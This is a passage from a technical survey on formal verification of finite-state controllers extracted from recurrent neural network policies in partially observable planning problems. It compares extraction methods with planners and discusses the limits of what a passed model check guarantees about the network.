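Carr and colleagues compared their method with two planners. PRISM-POMDP extends the PRISM model checker to partial observability, and SolvePOMDP approximates the best value at selected beliefs. The table shows some of the results. Navigation and Slippery are measured by the probability of success, and the others by expected reward, so higher values are better.

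| Problem | Planner | Planner's result | Extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 × 3 | PRISM-POMDP | 0.84 in 74 s | 0.80 in 123 s |
| Navigation, 5 × 5 | PRISM-POMDP | out of memory | 0.95 in 312 s |
| Slippery, 4 × 4 | PRISM-POMDP | 0.90 in 5 s | 0.80 in 180 s |
| Grid, 5 × 5 | SolvePOMDP | −5.42 in 2 s | −5.91 in 250 s |
| Grid, 10 × 10 | both | out of memory | −12.92 in 1,031 s |
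| RockSample, 4 × 4, 4 rocks | SolvePOMDP | 18.04 in 0.4 s | 16.11 in 114 s |

The planners did better on small problems but soon ran out of memory on larger ones. The largest Navigation problem that PRISM-POMDP could handle had 1,088 states. The extraction method took about 17 hours on one with more than 4 million states, and the resulting controller succeeded with probability 0.97.

Carr and colleagues describe their controllers as within 2 percent of the optimum, but their table has larger gaps, such as 0.80 against 0.90 on the small slippery grid.

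The clearest shortfall was on RockSample, mainly because the informed agent that produced the training data never needed to check a rock. Extraction may have added to the shortfall. With five rocks, a controller with hand-designed node updates earned 18.4, compared with 15.0 for the extracted one.

### SAYNT

Planners have improved since then. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2023), in *Search and Explore*, introduced SAYNT, which combines two methods with different weaknesses.

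In the first method, Storm explores the beliefs reachable from the initial one, up to some limit, and switches to a fixed, usually simple, policy at the edge of the explored region. This works badly when the agent can reach infinitely many beliefs and the fixed policy is poor. In one small example, the best policy repeats a single action and takes 4 steps on average, while the policy found by exploring 1,000 beliefs takes about 4.1.

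The second method searches through controllers with a given number of nodes. PAYNT uses model checking to reject large groups of controllers at once, and allows more nodes after it has finished with smaller controllers. The search becomes slow when the task needs memory. Another small example has only nine reachable beliefs, so exploring them solves it at once, but PAYNT had to consider about 20 billion controllers before it found the best one, which has three nodes. It needed 105 model checks to find this controller and another 440 to prove that no three-node controller is better.

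SAYNT alternates between belief exploration and PAYNT. The controllers that PAYNT finds replace the fixed policy at the edge of the explored region, and the policies from belief exploration guide PAYNT's search. In the second example, this guidance reduced the number of checks needed to find the best controller from 105 to 23. On a problem built to be hard for both methods, belief exploration alone gave a policy that takes 18,870 steps on average, PAYNT alone gave one that takes 8,223, and SAYNT found the optimum of 4,805.

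Hudák and colleagues gave SAYNT 30 minutes on each of their seven benchmarks, about the time their own method took for training and extraction. Their controllers did better than SAYNT's on the five largest. On drone-2-8-1 they reached the goal with probability 0.58, compared with 0.40 for SAYNT, and on evade-n17 the figures were about 0.85 and 0.58. All ten of their controllers beat SAYNT on each of the five, giving a p-value of 1/1,024, the lowest possible with ten runs. On the large models, SAYNT mostly failed to improve on its initial memoryless policy.

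SAYNT did clearly better on rocks-16, with a cost of 36.9 against 48.7 for the SIG's controllers. Most of this gap existed before extraction, because the networks had learned a worse policy, with a cost of 48.2. On maze-10, the networks' simulated value of 8.86 was above SAYNT's 8.59, but extraction loss left the controllers slightly below SAYNT.

The choice of benchmarks favours the networks, because Hudák and colleagues set out to study problems beyond the reach of existing planners and enlarged two of the models to do so. They also worked on the training setup, for example by adding a reward of 40 for reaching the goal in some models and choosing the discount factor by experiment. SAYNT needs no comparable preparation. The results are good evidence that networks can handle larger models, but an engineer with a new problem may need time to make the training work.

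### RFPG and families of environments

For hidden-model POMDPs, the main direct method is RFPG, which Galesloot and colleagues published in the same paper that introduced these models. It treats the entries of the controller's own tables as adjustable parameters and improves them as follows:

1. Use PAYNT to find the member of the family in which the controller does worst.
2. Compute how the controller's exact value in that member changes with each parameter, and adjust the parameters to improve it. Do this ten times.
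3. Return to step 1 until time runs out, then output the best controller found.

RFPG resembles Lexpop's training loop, but its controller is finite from the start, so it needs no extraction step. Galesloot and colleagues compared RFPG with methods that plan for only ten members of a family of environments. On a family of about 131,000 environments, the best of these methods achieved 64 percent of RFPG's worst-case value. On some smaller families, they matched or beat RFPG.

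Hudák and colleagues then compared RFPG with Lexpop, using ten seeds and allowing an hour per run. The table gives interquartile means of the worst-case value, where higher is better.

| Family | States | Members | RFPG | Lexpop, Alergia | Lexpop, SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.2 | 290.2 | 294.7 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.1 | −226.0 | −218.3 |
| network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
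| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.2 | −161.0 | −163.2 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.4 | −172.8 | −170.5 |
| moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.8 | −159.0 | −86.9 |

RFPG won on the two families with the fewest states, even though both have thousands of members. The number of states matters more than the number of members because each adjustment in step 2 requires a calculation over the whole state space, while PAYNT can handle many similar members together.

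The largest differences, on drone-2-6-1 and the moving obstacles, are between Lexpop and a controller with no memory. RFPG could not finish its first round with a larger controller on these two problems, so Hudák and colleagues limited it to one node. On avoid, the methods were close. Only Alergia's advantage over RFPG was significant (p = 0.04), and RFPG produced the best single controller. Hudák and colleagues also left out the family of 131,000 environments, on which RFPG had shown its greatest advantage over older methods.

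### Learning a controller from a planner

Chakraborty and colleagues keep the automata learning and the model checking but replace the trained network with a planner. Their method, CPLUS, uses DESPOT, a program that chooses an action by sampling possible futures from the current history. DESPOT is normally used while the agent is running, and it gives no guarantee in advance. CPLUS turns its choices into a controller that Storm can check:

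1. Ask DESPOT which action to take after a selection of histories.
2. Build a controller by assigning histories to the same node if DESPOT's answers do not distinguish them.
3. Let Storm compute the probability that this controller stays safe. If it is above the required threshold, stop.
4. Otherwise, take a set of unsafe runs from Storm that together are likely enough to violate the requirement. Look along them for a history after which DESPOT would have acted differently, add what follows it to the questions, and return to step 2.

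For example, suppose the robot on the colored grid from an earlier section must stay safe with probability above 0.7. The first controller has one node and always moves right. Four successful moves in a row take the robot off the grid, which happens with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the check fails. At the fourth step of this run, DESPOT would move the robot up instead of right, and the additional questions show that the controller needs to count. The next controller has four nodes and keeps the robot safe with probability 0.73, so it passes.

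If DESPOT follows a finite-state policy that meets the requirement with a small margin, CPLUS will eventually find a suitable controller. CPLUS may find nothing to correct and then report failure if DESPOT's choices are not good enough.

CPLUS does best on tasks that need many nodes but have few observations. In one, a robot has to move right 50 times and then down, without being able to tell the cells apart. CPLUS found a 53-node controller in 139 seconds, while PAYNT found none in ten minutes. In another, a player draws from a five-card deck with one card missing and has to guess the missing card. CPLUS found a 118-node controller in 45 seconds, and PAYNT again found none. These controllers have far more memory than the three-node ones that Hudák and colleagues extracted.

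Storm's belief exploration also solved both tasks, and CPLUS can use the resulting policy in place of DESPOT. In the card game, this gave a controller with 47 nodes, whereas Storm's exploration had covered 919 beliefs. The smaller controller may perform worse, however, because CPLUS only had to find one that wins with probability above 0.5, while Storm's policy wins with probability 0.85.

CPLUS does worse when a tiny controller is enough. On five random 20 × 20 grids with a required safety probability of 0.5, it failed on all five, while PAYNT solved four in about 0.01 seconds each with a single-node controller. CPLUS also slows down when there are many observations, because the learning algorithm has to consider every observation after every history it keeps. Its test problems have at most 66 observations and at most about 400 states, whereas Hudák and colleagues extracted controllers for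 models with up to 158,000 observations and 520,000 states. The two methods have not been tested on the same problems, but CPLUS in its present form probably could not handle models of that size.

Chakraborty and colleagues recommend using CPLUS as one of several methods. The other comparisons support this, since direct planners did better on several small problems and networks did better on most of the large ones. If time allows, an engineer can run a planner and an extraction method on the same model, compute the value of each controller, and keep the better one.

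## What a passed check guarantees

When Storm computes a trap probability of 0 for an extracted controller, the result holds for that controller in that model of the environment. It applies to the real environment only if the model is right, and it does not cover the recurrent network the controller came from. Carr and colleagues describe the controller as only a prediction extracted from the network, and write that the guarantees "do not directly carry over to the RNN-based policy".

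### A network that forgets

Suppose a network always turns the right way in the corridor after R. After L, it remembers the sign for seven corridor observations. At the eighth, its hidden state drifts too far, and from then on it turns right at the junction. It enters the trap if the run begins with L and the agent then stays in the corridor seven times in a row:

½ × (½)⁷ = 1/256 ≈ 0.0039

An engineer extracts a controller from recorded runs that happen to have at most seven corridor observations. The network turns correctly in all of them, so the result is the two-node controller that remembers the sign, which has a trap probability of 0. If the permitted probability is 0.001, the controller passes, but the network's trap probability is almost four times the limit.

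Such recordings are quite likely. Each run has a 1/256 chance of showing the fault, so 100 runs miss it with probability (255/256)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.68. Testing the network itself 100 times would miss the fault with the same probability. The engineer needs 766 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

Longer recordings may not be enough, because the controller also needs enough nodes to represent the fault. A deterministic controller that copies this network exactly has to count corridor observations after L, which takes nine nodes. With only two or three nodes, extraction has to simplify the network's behavior and may remove the fault. A bottleneck can also remove it. If the code for "L, corridor" leads back to itself, the discretized network keeps the sign forever, even though the original hidden state would have drifted. The check then applies to the repaired policy rather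 than the original network.

Trained policies do fail in this way. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, trained LSTM policies on a series of T-mazes in which every corridor begins with a new sign. Policies trained on corridors of random lengths up to 5 always succeeded at those lengths, even with ten corridors in a row, but succeeded only part of the time in corridors of length 10. A controller extracted from runs at the trained lengths would be based on recordings that contain no failures.

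A likely cause is that long runs produce hidden states that never occurred in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, found evidence for this in recurrent language models. In one model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the standard deviation of the state almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. Brief extra training from more varied starting states let such models handle sequences of up to 128,000 tokens. Fixing the fault may therefore take little extra training, but the engineer has to know about it first, and checking the controller won't reveal it.

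Even very simple networks can match on short runs and differ on long ones. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) studies linear recurrent networks in a setting where all the best solutions to the training problem behave identically up to the training length, but some generalize much better than others beyond it.

### Fidelity and rare failures

In the forgetting example, the controller and the network disagree on a single action in one of every 256 runs. Runs average four actions, so the two agree on 1,023 of every 1,024 actions, a fidelity of 99.9 percent.

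Fidelity is an average over all steps, but safety may depend on very few of them. In a task with 400 steps per run and one dangerous decision, a controller could match 99.75 percent of the network's actions and still differ on the dangerous decision every time. Extraction methods tend to have the same weakness because they usually minimize average error over the recorded steps, so rare histories have little influence on the result.

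In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) trained seven networks to recognize possible chains of contact between people, as in tracing an infection. The networks averaged 99 percent accuracy on test data, yet all seven accepted chains that the specification ruled out, including chains of only two people. The training and test data came from chains of 5 to 15 people, so the accuracy figure did not measure performance on such short ones. These experiments compare networks with a specification, not controllers with networks, but a fidelity score has the same limitation.

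Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the share of plausible hidden states in which an agent, on reaching a given cell, would choose an action that leads to a collision. On an 8 × 8 grid, the share was about 13 percent, although the policies had performed well in training. The method samples hidden states evenly and keeps those that a classifier judges feasible, so a state that almost never occurs counts as much as a common one, and the figure is not the percentage of runs that end in a collision. But the result does show that a policy can earn a good average return and still act badly from many hidden states.

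Comparing the values of the two policies does not show whether they choose the same actions. Hudák and colleagues use the word "fidelity" when they test whether extraction preserves a policy's value, but two policies with the same value can fail in different situations. Suppose the corridor controller forgot R after eight observations, while the network forgot L. Both would have a trap probability of 1/256, but they would never fail in the same run. If every run began with L, the network's trap probability would double to 1/128 and the controller's would fall to 0.

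### Errors in both directions

A controller can also be less safe than its network. The counting machine enters the trap in half of all runs, although it came from recordings of a network that always turned correctly.

A two-node controller extracted from the forgetful network can look safer or less safe than the network, depending on whether the recorded runs happen to include the fault. If none of the 100 runs shows it, the controller looks perfect. If one does, the controller would probably turn right at node "left" about once in 50 times, because about 50 of the runs begin with L. Its trap probability would then be about 0.01, more than twice the network's.

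In Hudák and colleagues' single-environment experiments, the networks' average values were at least as good as the controllers' on all seven benchmarks. A controller's computed value may therefore often be a cautious estimate of the network's average performance, but it is not a safe guide to the network's rare failures, because the network may have faults that the extraction removed.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe how both passes and failures can mislead when a finite machine is extracted from a network that classifies sequences. A pass is only as reliable as the machine's approximation of the network, and a failure may be spurious because the machine has a fault that the network lacks.

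Failures are easier to follow up than passes. The engineer can take a failing run of the controller, feed its observations to the network, and compute the probability that the network would produce the same run. In the corridor, the run in which the forgetful network enters the trap after L and exactly eight corridor observations has probability 1/512, or about 0.002. The probability of this run alone exceeds the limit of 0.001, which proves that the network fails, whereas no single successful run could prove that it passes.

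Checking an extracted machine can miss violations even when the network has many faults, so a clean result can be weak evidence that the network is correct. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested networks on 138 specifications that a perfectly trained network would have met. All the networks had more than 95 percent accuracy on their training data. Random sampling found genuine violations in 122 cases, while checking an extracted machine found them in only 30. Extraction took more than seven minutes on average, with a limit of ten, so many violations were probably missed because of timeouts and not false passes.

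### The environment model

The remaining assumptions matter even if the engineer deploys the controller and never uses the network again. (They come on top of the requirement that the checker's own arithmetic is accurate.)

The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model describes. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, including Carr and Topcu, write in their 2023 survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that "provable guarantees relate to the model and not the actual system". They regard ensuring that the formal model agrees with assumptions made earlier in a system's design as the biggest barrier to certification.

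One example is a self-driving car with three components: a planner that chose a path, a steering controller that limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, and a safety system that braked when the car strayed from its path near an obstacle. Each was straightforward on its own. But on a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the car stray, the safety system slowed it down, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further, so the car could get stuck in the middle of an intersection. If an engineer had checked the planner against a model in which the car always follows its path, the result would have been correct for that model but missed the problem.

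Smaller errors can also change the result of a check. The corridor controller with error rates of 0.012 after L and 0.004 after R met a limit of 0.01 because the two signs were equally common. If 90 percent of real runs begin with L, its trap probability is 0.0112, which exceeds the limit.

The length of the wait doesn't affect the two-node controller, which always turns correctly, but it strongly affects the forgetful network. If the agent leaves the corridor with probability 0.1 at each step instead of 1/2, it makes at least eight corridor observations in 48 percent of runs, and the network's trap probability rises from 0.004 to 0.24. An engineer who relied on the controller's check while running the network would then have a serious problem that had not shown up in the check or in 100 simulated runs.

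Checking a controller against a whole family of environments, as with hidden-model POMDPs, weakens the assumption that the environment model is correct, but the true environment still has to be in the family.

### The observations

The model also has to produce the observations that the controller will receive in use. Suppose a real camera misreads the corridor's sign 2 percent of the time, while the model assumes perfect readings. The checker computes a trap probability of 0 for the two-node controller, but in use the probability is 0.02, because the controller remembers the misread sign and acts on it. The engineer can fix this by adding the misreadings to the model, if someone has measured how often they occur.

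Camera images make this much harder. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a generative network and joins that network to the controller. The combined network takes a state as its input, and existing methods can verify it. The guarantee covers only the images that the generator produces, so it doesn't apply to real images with glare or a dirty lens if the generated images lack them.

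Observations can also contain more information than the designer intended. Li and colleagues deliberately leaked a clue about the correct slot into their simulated robot's observations, and its success rate rose from 0.59 to 0.96. If a simulator and a formal model share such a leak, a controller that relies on it will pass its check but may fail in the real environment, where the clue is missing. Such leaks can be hard to notice. A rule for detecting policies with unusually little memory flagged only 1 of 96 runs, because the policies' memory could still contain other information.

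### The table and the deployed program

The checker needs an entry for every pair of node and observation that a run can reach, and each entry must match what the deployed program will do. The entries don't have to match the network.

The result of a check may not hold for the deployed program if the model and the program treat an entry differently. Suppose the corridor controller has no entry for node "right" and the observation "corridor". The script that builds the composed model fills the gap by making the agent walk forward and leaving the node unchanged, so the checker computes a trap probability of 0. The deployed program also makes the agent walk forward, but it handles missing entries by returning to the initial node, "left". This erases every R from memory at the first corridor observation, and the agent enters the trap in half of all runs.

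Even when the table is complete, the deployed program can differ from the checked controller, because engineers sometimes replace a policy's random choices with its most likely choice. For example, a two-node controller might wait by leaving its first node with probability 1/10 at each step. A program that always takes the most likely option would wait at that node forever.

If an engineer compresses a controller's table of hundreds of thousands of rows into a small neural network, the program in use will again differ from the controller that was checked. According to *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (2023), the correctness guarantee then no longer holds unless something corrects the network's outputs.

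The engineer could also deploy the network with its bottleneck in place. This is equivalent to deploying the controller only if all of the network's memory passes through the bottleneck. On a task that requires two bits of memory, Li and colleagues measured a discrete code taken from a GRU that kept its continuous hidden state. The code carried only 1.06 bits, because the rest of the information was in the continuous state. A controller built from this code would lack information that the running network used.

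| Deployed program | What a passed check provides |
|---|---|
| The controller's table, with the same random choices | A guarantee, if the environment and observations match the model |
| The network with a bottleneck that carries all its memory | The same guarantee, if every reachable table entry came from querying this network |
| The network with some memory outside the bottleneck | Evidence about a similar policy |
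| The original network | Evidence about a similar policy |

### Which policy to deploy

Hudák and colleagues treat the extracted controller as the final product because Storm can evaluate it formally, "unlike neural policies". If an engineer deploys this controller, a poor extraction reduces performance but does not make the check unsound.

Carr and colleagues are less consistent in their wording. They warn that guarantees do not carry over to the network, but they also describe their primary aim as providing "provable guarantees on RNN-based policies". The two statements are compatible if an "RNN-based policy" can mean the controller extracted from a network, but elsewhere the paper uses the term for the network itself. Their soundness claim is more careful, since it concerns the induced behavior, which is the environment's behavior under the controller. An engineer who read only the broader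 phrase might deploy the network, which the guarantees do not cover.

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) takes a more favorable view of checks as evidence about the network. It concludes that the machines extracted from certain recurrent networks are accurate enough to stand in for them in verification, and it calls faithful extraction crucial. This conclusion is most convincing for small problems where the correct machine is known, such as the Tomita grammars. For most trained policies, the engineer has only a fidelity score, and failures like the one in the corridor can occur even when that score is high.

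A passed check shows that a safe policy exists for the model. If the controller and the original network also agree on many varied runs, the network is less likely to fail often. Agreement on only 100 runs gives little support for the claim that the network's failure probability is at most 0.001.

An engineer may still have good reason to prefer the network, since it can fail less often, as on intercept-16. But a controller that meets the requirement is the safer choice, because the engineer has a computed probability for the program that will run. If no controller passes, the network might still meet the requirement, but that has not been checked.

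## Extending a guarantee to the network itself

An engineer who wants to deploy the recurrent network can either bound how far it departs from a checked controller or analyze the network directly. The bounds are often too loose to be useful. Direct analysis works, but most published examples involve small networks and runs of about ten steps.

### Bounding the distance to a checked controller

Suppose that after some history the network turns left with probability 0.95 and the controller with probability 0.93, and that each otherwise turns right. The total variation distance between the two action distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences over all actions, which is ½ × (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02. A program can draw both actions together so that they differ with this probability. Both policies turn left with probability 0.93, both turn right with probability 0.05, and with probability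 0.02 the network turns left while the controller turns right. Each policy still follows its own distribution, which makes this joint draw a coupling.

Now suppose the distance is at most ε after every possible history. Imagine the two policies running in two copies of the environment that share their random numbers, with coupled actions:

1. Both runs start in the same state.
2. As long as all actions so far have matched, the two histories are identical, so the next actions match with probability at least 1 − ε.
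3. All *T* actions therefore match with probability at least (1 − ε)^*T*.
4. If they all match, the runs are identical, and any event, such as entering the trap, happens in both or in neither.

The probability of any event within *T* steps therefore differs between the two policies by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^*T*

(If the controller chooses its nodes at random, its action distribution after a history is an average over the nodes it might be in.)

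For *T* = 600, the step limit in Hudák and colleagues' simulations, the bound is 0.998 at ε = 0.01, which is almost uninformative, and 0.058 at ε = 0.0001. A bound below 0.001 would require ε to be less than about two in a million.

No tighter bound is possible without knowing more about the environment. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge. If the network walks off with probability ε at each step and the controller never does, their probabilities of falling within *T* steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^*T*. The bound is tighter when few steps offer a choice. In the corridor, the agent chooses only at the junction, so the probabilities of reaching the trap differ by at most ε, however long the wait.

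The difficulty is that ε must cover every possible history. The network that forgets L after eight corridor observations then turns right, while the two-node controller turns left. The distance after that history is 1, so ε is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. An engineer who estimated ε from 100 sampled runs would probably miss the fault, get an estimate of 0, and wrongly conclude that the network never enters the trap. More samples don't remove the problem, because ε is a maximum and one unseen history can raise it to 1.

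An average is easier to estimate. Let *D* be the expected sum of the distances along a run of the controller. At each step, the probability that the coupled actions differ for the first time is at most the average distance at that step. Summing these bounds shows that the probability of any event differs by at most *D* between the controller and the network. For the forgetful network, 1 run in 256 contains a junction where the distance is 1, so *D* = 1/256, which is exactly the network's trap probability.

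To bound the gap between the policies at a chosen confidence level, the engineer can run the controller, give the network the same history, draw coupled actions from the two, and record whether the actions ever differ. The probability that they differ during a run is at least the gap and at most *D*. If they never differ in 2,995 independent runs, the engineer can state with 95 percent confidence that the gap is at most 0.001.

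The engineer could support the same limit on the network's trap probability without any controller, by running the network alone 2,995 times, if it never entered the trap. The comparison is more useful when there are many requirements, since one set of runs covers every event. The comparison also depends on the environment, whereas the bound with ε holds in any environment with the same observations and actions. In the corridor, for instance, *D* rises if the agent tends to wait longer.

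### Exploring the network's hidden states

The network's hidden state depends only on the history. If each step has finitely many possible observations, only finitely many hidden vectors can occur within *T* steps. The engineer can therefore explore pairs (*s*, *h*) of environment state and exact hidden vector for *T* steps, just as they would explore environment states for a memoryless policy. The resulting Markov chain describes the original network, so the engineer doesn't need to extract a finite-state controller.

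In the corridor, this takes little computation. Within 12 steps, each side has one sign pair, at most 12 corridor pairs and at most 11 junction pairs. The goal and the trap count only once each, because their hidden vectors no longer matter, so the total is at most 50. Each further step adds at most four pairs.

The forgetful network can first enter the trap at step 10, after L, eight corridor observations and the junction. The probability of this run is 1/512, which already exceeds the limit of 0.001, so ten steps prove that the network fails. After 12 steps, the trap probability is 7/2,048, or about 0.0034, and 1/1,024 of all runs are still on their way. The network's trap probability over unlimited time must therefore lie between 0.0034 and 0.0044. (It is 0.0039.)

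The same calculation can prove that a good network is safe. If a network turns correctly in every explored case, only the unfinished runs could still enter the trap. Their total probability after 12 steps is 1/1,024, which is below 0.001, so the network meets the limit for corridors of any length even though the program has explored only 12 steps. Twelve steps are enough because long waits are rare. If the agent left the corridor with probability 0.01 per step, the engineer would have to explore almost 700 steps, which is still feasible here because the number of pairs grows linearly.

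In most environments, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With three possible observations at every step, there are about 530,000 histories of length 12 and 3.5 billion of length 20, and a network with continuous memory may compute a different vector for each. An engineer can explore the most likely histories first and allow every action in the unexplored part, as with gaps in a controller's table. The bounds are then tight only if a manageable number of histories accounts for nearly all the probability.

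Exploration also gives the true value of ε for the first *T* steps, because it covers every history of that length. By then, however, the engineer can compute the network's probabilities directly and doesn't need the bound. The exploring program should use the same arithmetic as the deployed one, because a small rounding difference can grow over many steps.

### Unrolling the network

Other methods reason about whole sets of hidden vectors at once, which also allows continuous environment states. They usually require a network of ReLU units, which output max(0, *x*). Such a unit is linear on each side of zero, so a solver can represent it with linear constraints and one binary variable β that records the side:

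*y* ≥ *x*, *y* ≥ 0, *y* ≤ *x* + *M*(1 − β), *y* ≤ *M*β

Here *M* is a number larger than any value the unit can take. With β = 1 the constraints force *y* = *x*, and with β = 0 they force *y* = 0. The engineer writes the environment the same way, approximating any curved function with straight pieces, and asks the solver for a run that violates the requirement. If no such run exists, the requirement holds from every starting state in the chosen set.

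Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, applied this idea to a network with 16 hidden units that had learned to keep a pendulum upright. They unrolled the network into one copy of the recurrent layer per step and checked how far left the pendulum could lean after up to eight steps.

The size of the verification problem and the time needed to check it depended heavily on how inputs travel through the unrolled network. In one version, the first layer multiplies all inputs by their weights, and later layers carry the results until they are needed. In the other, the layers carry the raw inputs, which makes the problem smaller because each observation has only two numbers before weighting and 16 after. At eight steps, carrying the raw inputs reduced the number of variables from 11,130 to 4,970 and the time for the slowest check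 from 693 seconds to 32.

When a requirement fails, the solver also returns an example of the failure. In one, the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the network pushes it in the same direction three times without ever pushing it back. Akintunde and colleagues suggest retraining the network after such a result and checking it again.

Each action depends on the whole history, and their encoding unrolls the network again from the first step for every action, so eight actions need 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) instead defines each hidden state from the previous one, which takes one copy per step.

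Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, make this faster by first computing a lower and an upper bound for every unit. These intervals are cheap but can be loose, as one of their examples shows. A network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and updates its memory *z* by

*z′* = max(0, *y*₁ − *y*₂ + *z*), with *y*₁ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁) and *y*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

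The value of *z* stays at 0 forever, because *y*₁ can never exceed *y*₂. The exact constraints preserve this relationship, but the intervals bound *y*₁ and *y*₂ separately and don't record that both come from the same inputs. Since *y*₁ is at most 1 and *y*₂ is at least 0, the interval upper bound on *z* rises by 1 at every step and reaches 3 after three steps.

Intervals still help the exact method by removing binary variables, which leaves the solver fewer cases to consider. Here they show that *x*₁ + *x*₂ is never negative, so *y*₂ equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ and needs no binary variable.

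Hosseini and colleagues compared the three approaches on Lunar Lander, using a policy with two recurrent layers of 32 units each. The table gives the time in seconds to check whether the lander's angle stays below π/30 after a given number of steps.

| Steps | Separate unrolling for each action | One copy per step | One copy per step, with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195.3 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
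| 8 | over 10,000 | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

The paper describes the gain from intervals as about an order of magnitude at larger numbers of steps, but at ten steps its results show a factor of about four. Dropping the separate unrollings produced the larger improvement. Even the fastest method took almost eight times as long for ten steps as for five, and a Lunar Lander episode usually lasts much longer than ten steps.

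*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes the full set of states that the system can reach. It represents this set as a hybrid zonotope, a set defined by linear constraints on continuous and binary variables. Every ReLU unit whose input could be on either side of zero adds a binary variable. To limit the number of binary variables, the engineer can keep only some of these units exact and replace each of the other units' graphs with the triangle that encloses it. If the input lies between −*a* and *b*, the triangle has area *ab*/2, and the method keeps the units with the largest triangles exact. The computed set then contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If it doesn't overlap the unsafe region, the system is safe for the number of steps analyzed.

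The method also works backwards from an unsafe region to the starting states that lead there, which gives the engineer concrete failures to study. In the example, a four-unit recurrent network models two carts joined by springs, and an eight-unit network controls them. Nine units had an undetermined sign by the fifth step, the last one computed. The result also depends on how well the four-unit network imitates the real carts.

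### Proofs for runs of any length

Hosseini and colleagues prove that questions about a fixed number of steps are decidable for these systems and that questions about unlimited time are undecidable in general. A proof for unlimited time can still succeed in particular cases if the engineer finds an inductive invariant, which is a set of pairs (*s*, *h*) that contains every starting pair and that no step can leave. If the set contains no unsafe pair, the system is safe forever.

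Suppose a corridor network stores a single number, 1 after the sign L and 0 after the sign R, and turns left at the junction if the number is at least 0.45. If each "corridor" observation multiplies the number by 0.9, a 1 falls to 0.48 after seven observations and 0.43 after eight, so the network loses the sign in longer corridors. Now suppose each observation instead changes the number *h* to min(1, 1.1*h*). Any number from 0.45 to 1 then stays in that range, and 0 stays 0. The number is therefore always in that range in runs that begin with L and always 0 in runs that begin with R. This invariant proves that the network retains the sign for any length of corridor, which no finite amount of unrolling could prove.

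Invariants are hard to find. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) generates them from fixed templates. Hosseini and colleagues search for them either by starting from the initial pairs and adding successors until nothing new appears, or by starting from all pairs and applying the update until only safe ones remain.

Proofs show that a CartPole policy with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced forever, and each check took less than 12 seconds. Checking times were much less predictable for a policy with one layer of 32 units. The strictest limit on the pole's angle took 41 seconds to check, while the checks for two looser limits ran past the 10,000-second cutoff. A proof for the strictest limit also covers the looser ones, so trying a stricter requirement may help when a check stalls. These proofs apply to a version of CartPole that replaces the trigonometric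 functions with straight-line segments.

Hosseini and Lomuscio's earlier method also covers unlimited time, but it ignores the link between the agent's history and its current state. It collects every action the network could take after any safe history, then checks whether each action is safe in every safe state. In the corridor, the collection contains both turns, and one of them is wrong at each junction, so the method cannot prove even a perfect network safe.

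All of these methods check only whether a violation is possible, not how likely it is. A network that samples its actions from a softmax layer gives every available action a positive probability, so it fails almost any such check. The experiments use deterministic policies instead. *Verified Probabilistic Policies* (2022) handles random choices by summarizing a policy's behavior as a decision process with intervals for its transition probabilities, then deriving probabilistic guarantees from it. Applying this to a recurrent policy would require summarizing the hidden states too.

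Piecewise-linear methods can only approximate the LSTM that Hudák and colleagues train, because its gates multiply curved functions together. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) analyzes a control loop that uses a GRU, another gated network, as a sensor. If a solver finds matrices that satisfy certain inequalities, the loop is stable, meaning it settles to its equilibrium from any starting point. This is a strong result about the network, but it does not give a trap probability.

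### Learned models with error bounds

The methods so far assume the engineer has a model of the environment. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, learn one from runs of a trained policy in an unknown, continuous environment. A variational autoencoder, which learns a compressed random code for its input, maps each environment state to one of finitely many discrete states. The same training produces a simpler policy that imitates the original, along with transition probabilities between the discrete states. A model checker can then analyze this distilled policy in the learned model.

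The guarantee limits how far the result can be from the truth. Let *L* be the average total variation distance between the next discrete state in the real environment and the learned model's prediction, over the steps that the distilled policy takes in the long run. For reachability,

E |Q(*s*, *a*) − Q̄(φ(*s*), *a*)| ≤ γ*L* / (1 − γ)

Q(*s*, *a*) is the discounted probability of reaching the target in the real environment after action *a* in state *s*. Q̄ is the same quantity in the learned model, which represents *s* by the discrete state φ(*s*). Discounting means that reaching the target after *t* steps counts as γ^*t* instead of 1.

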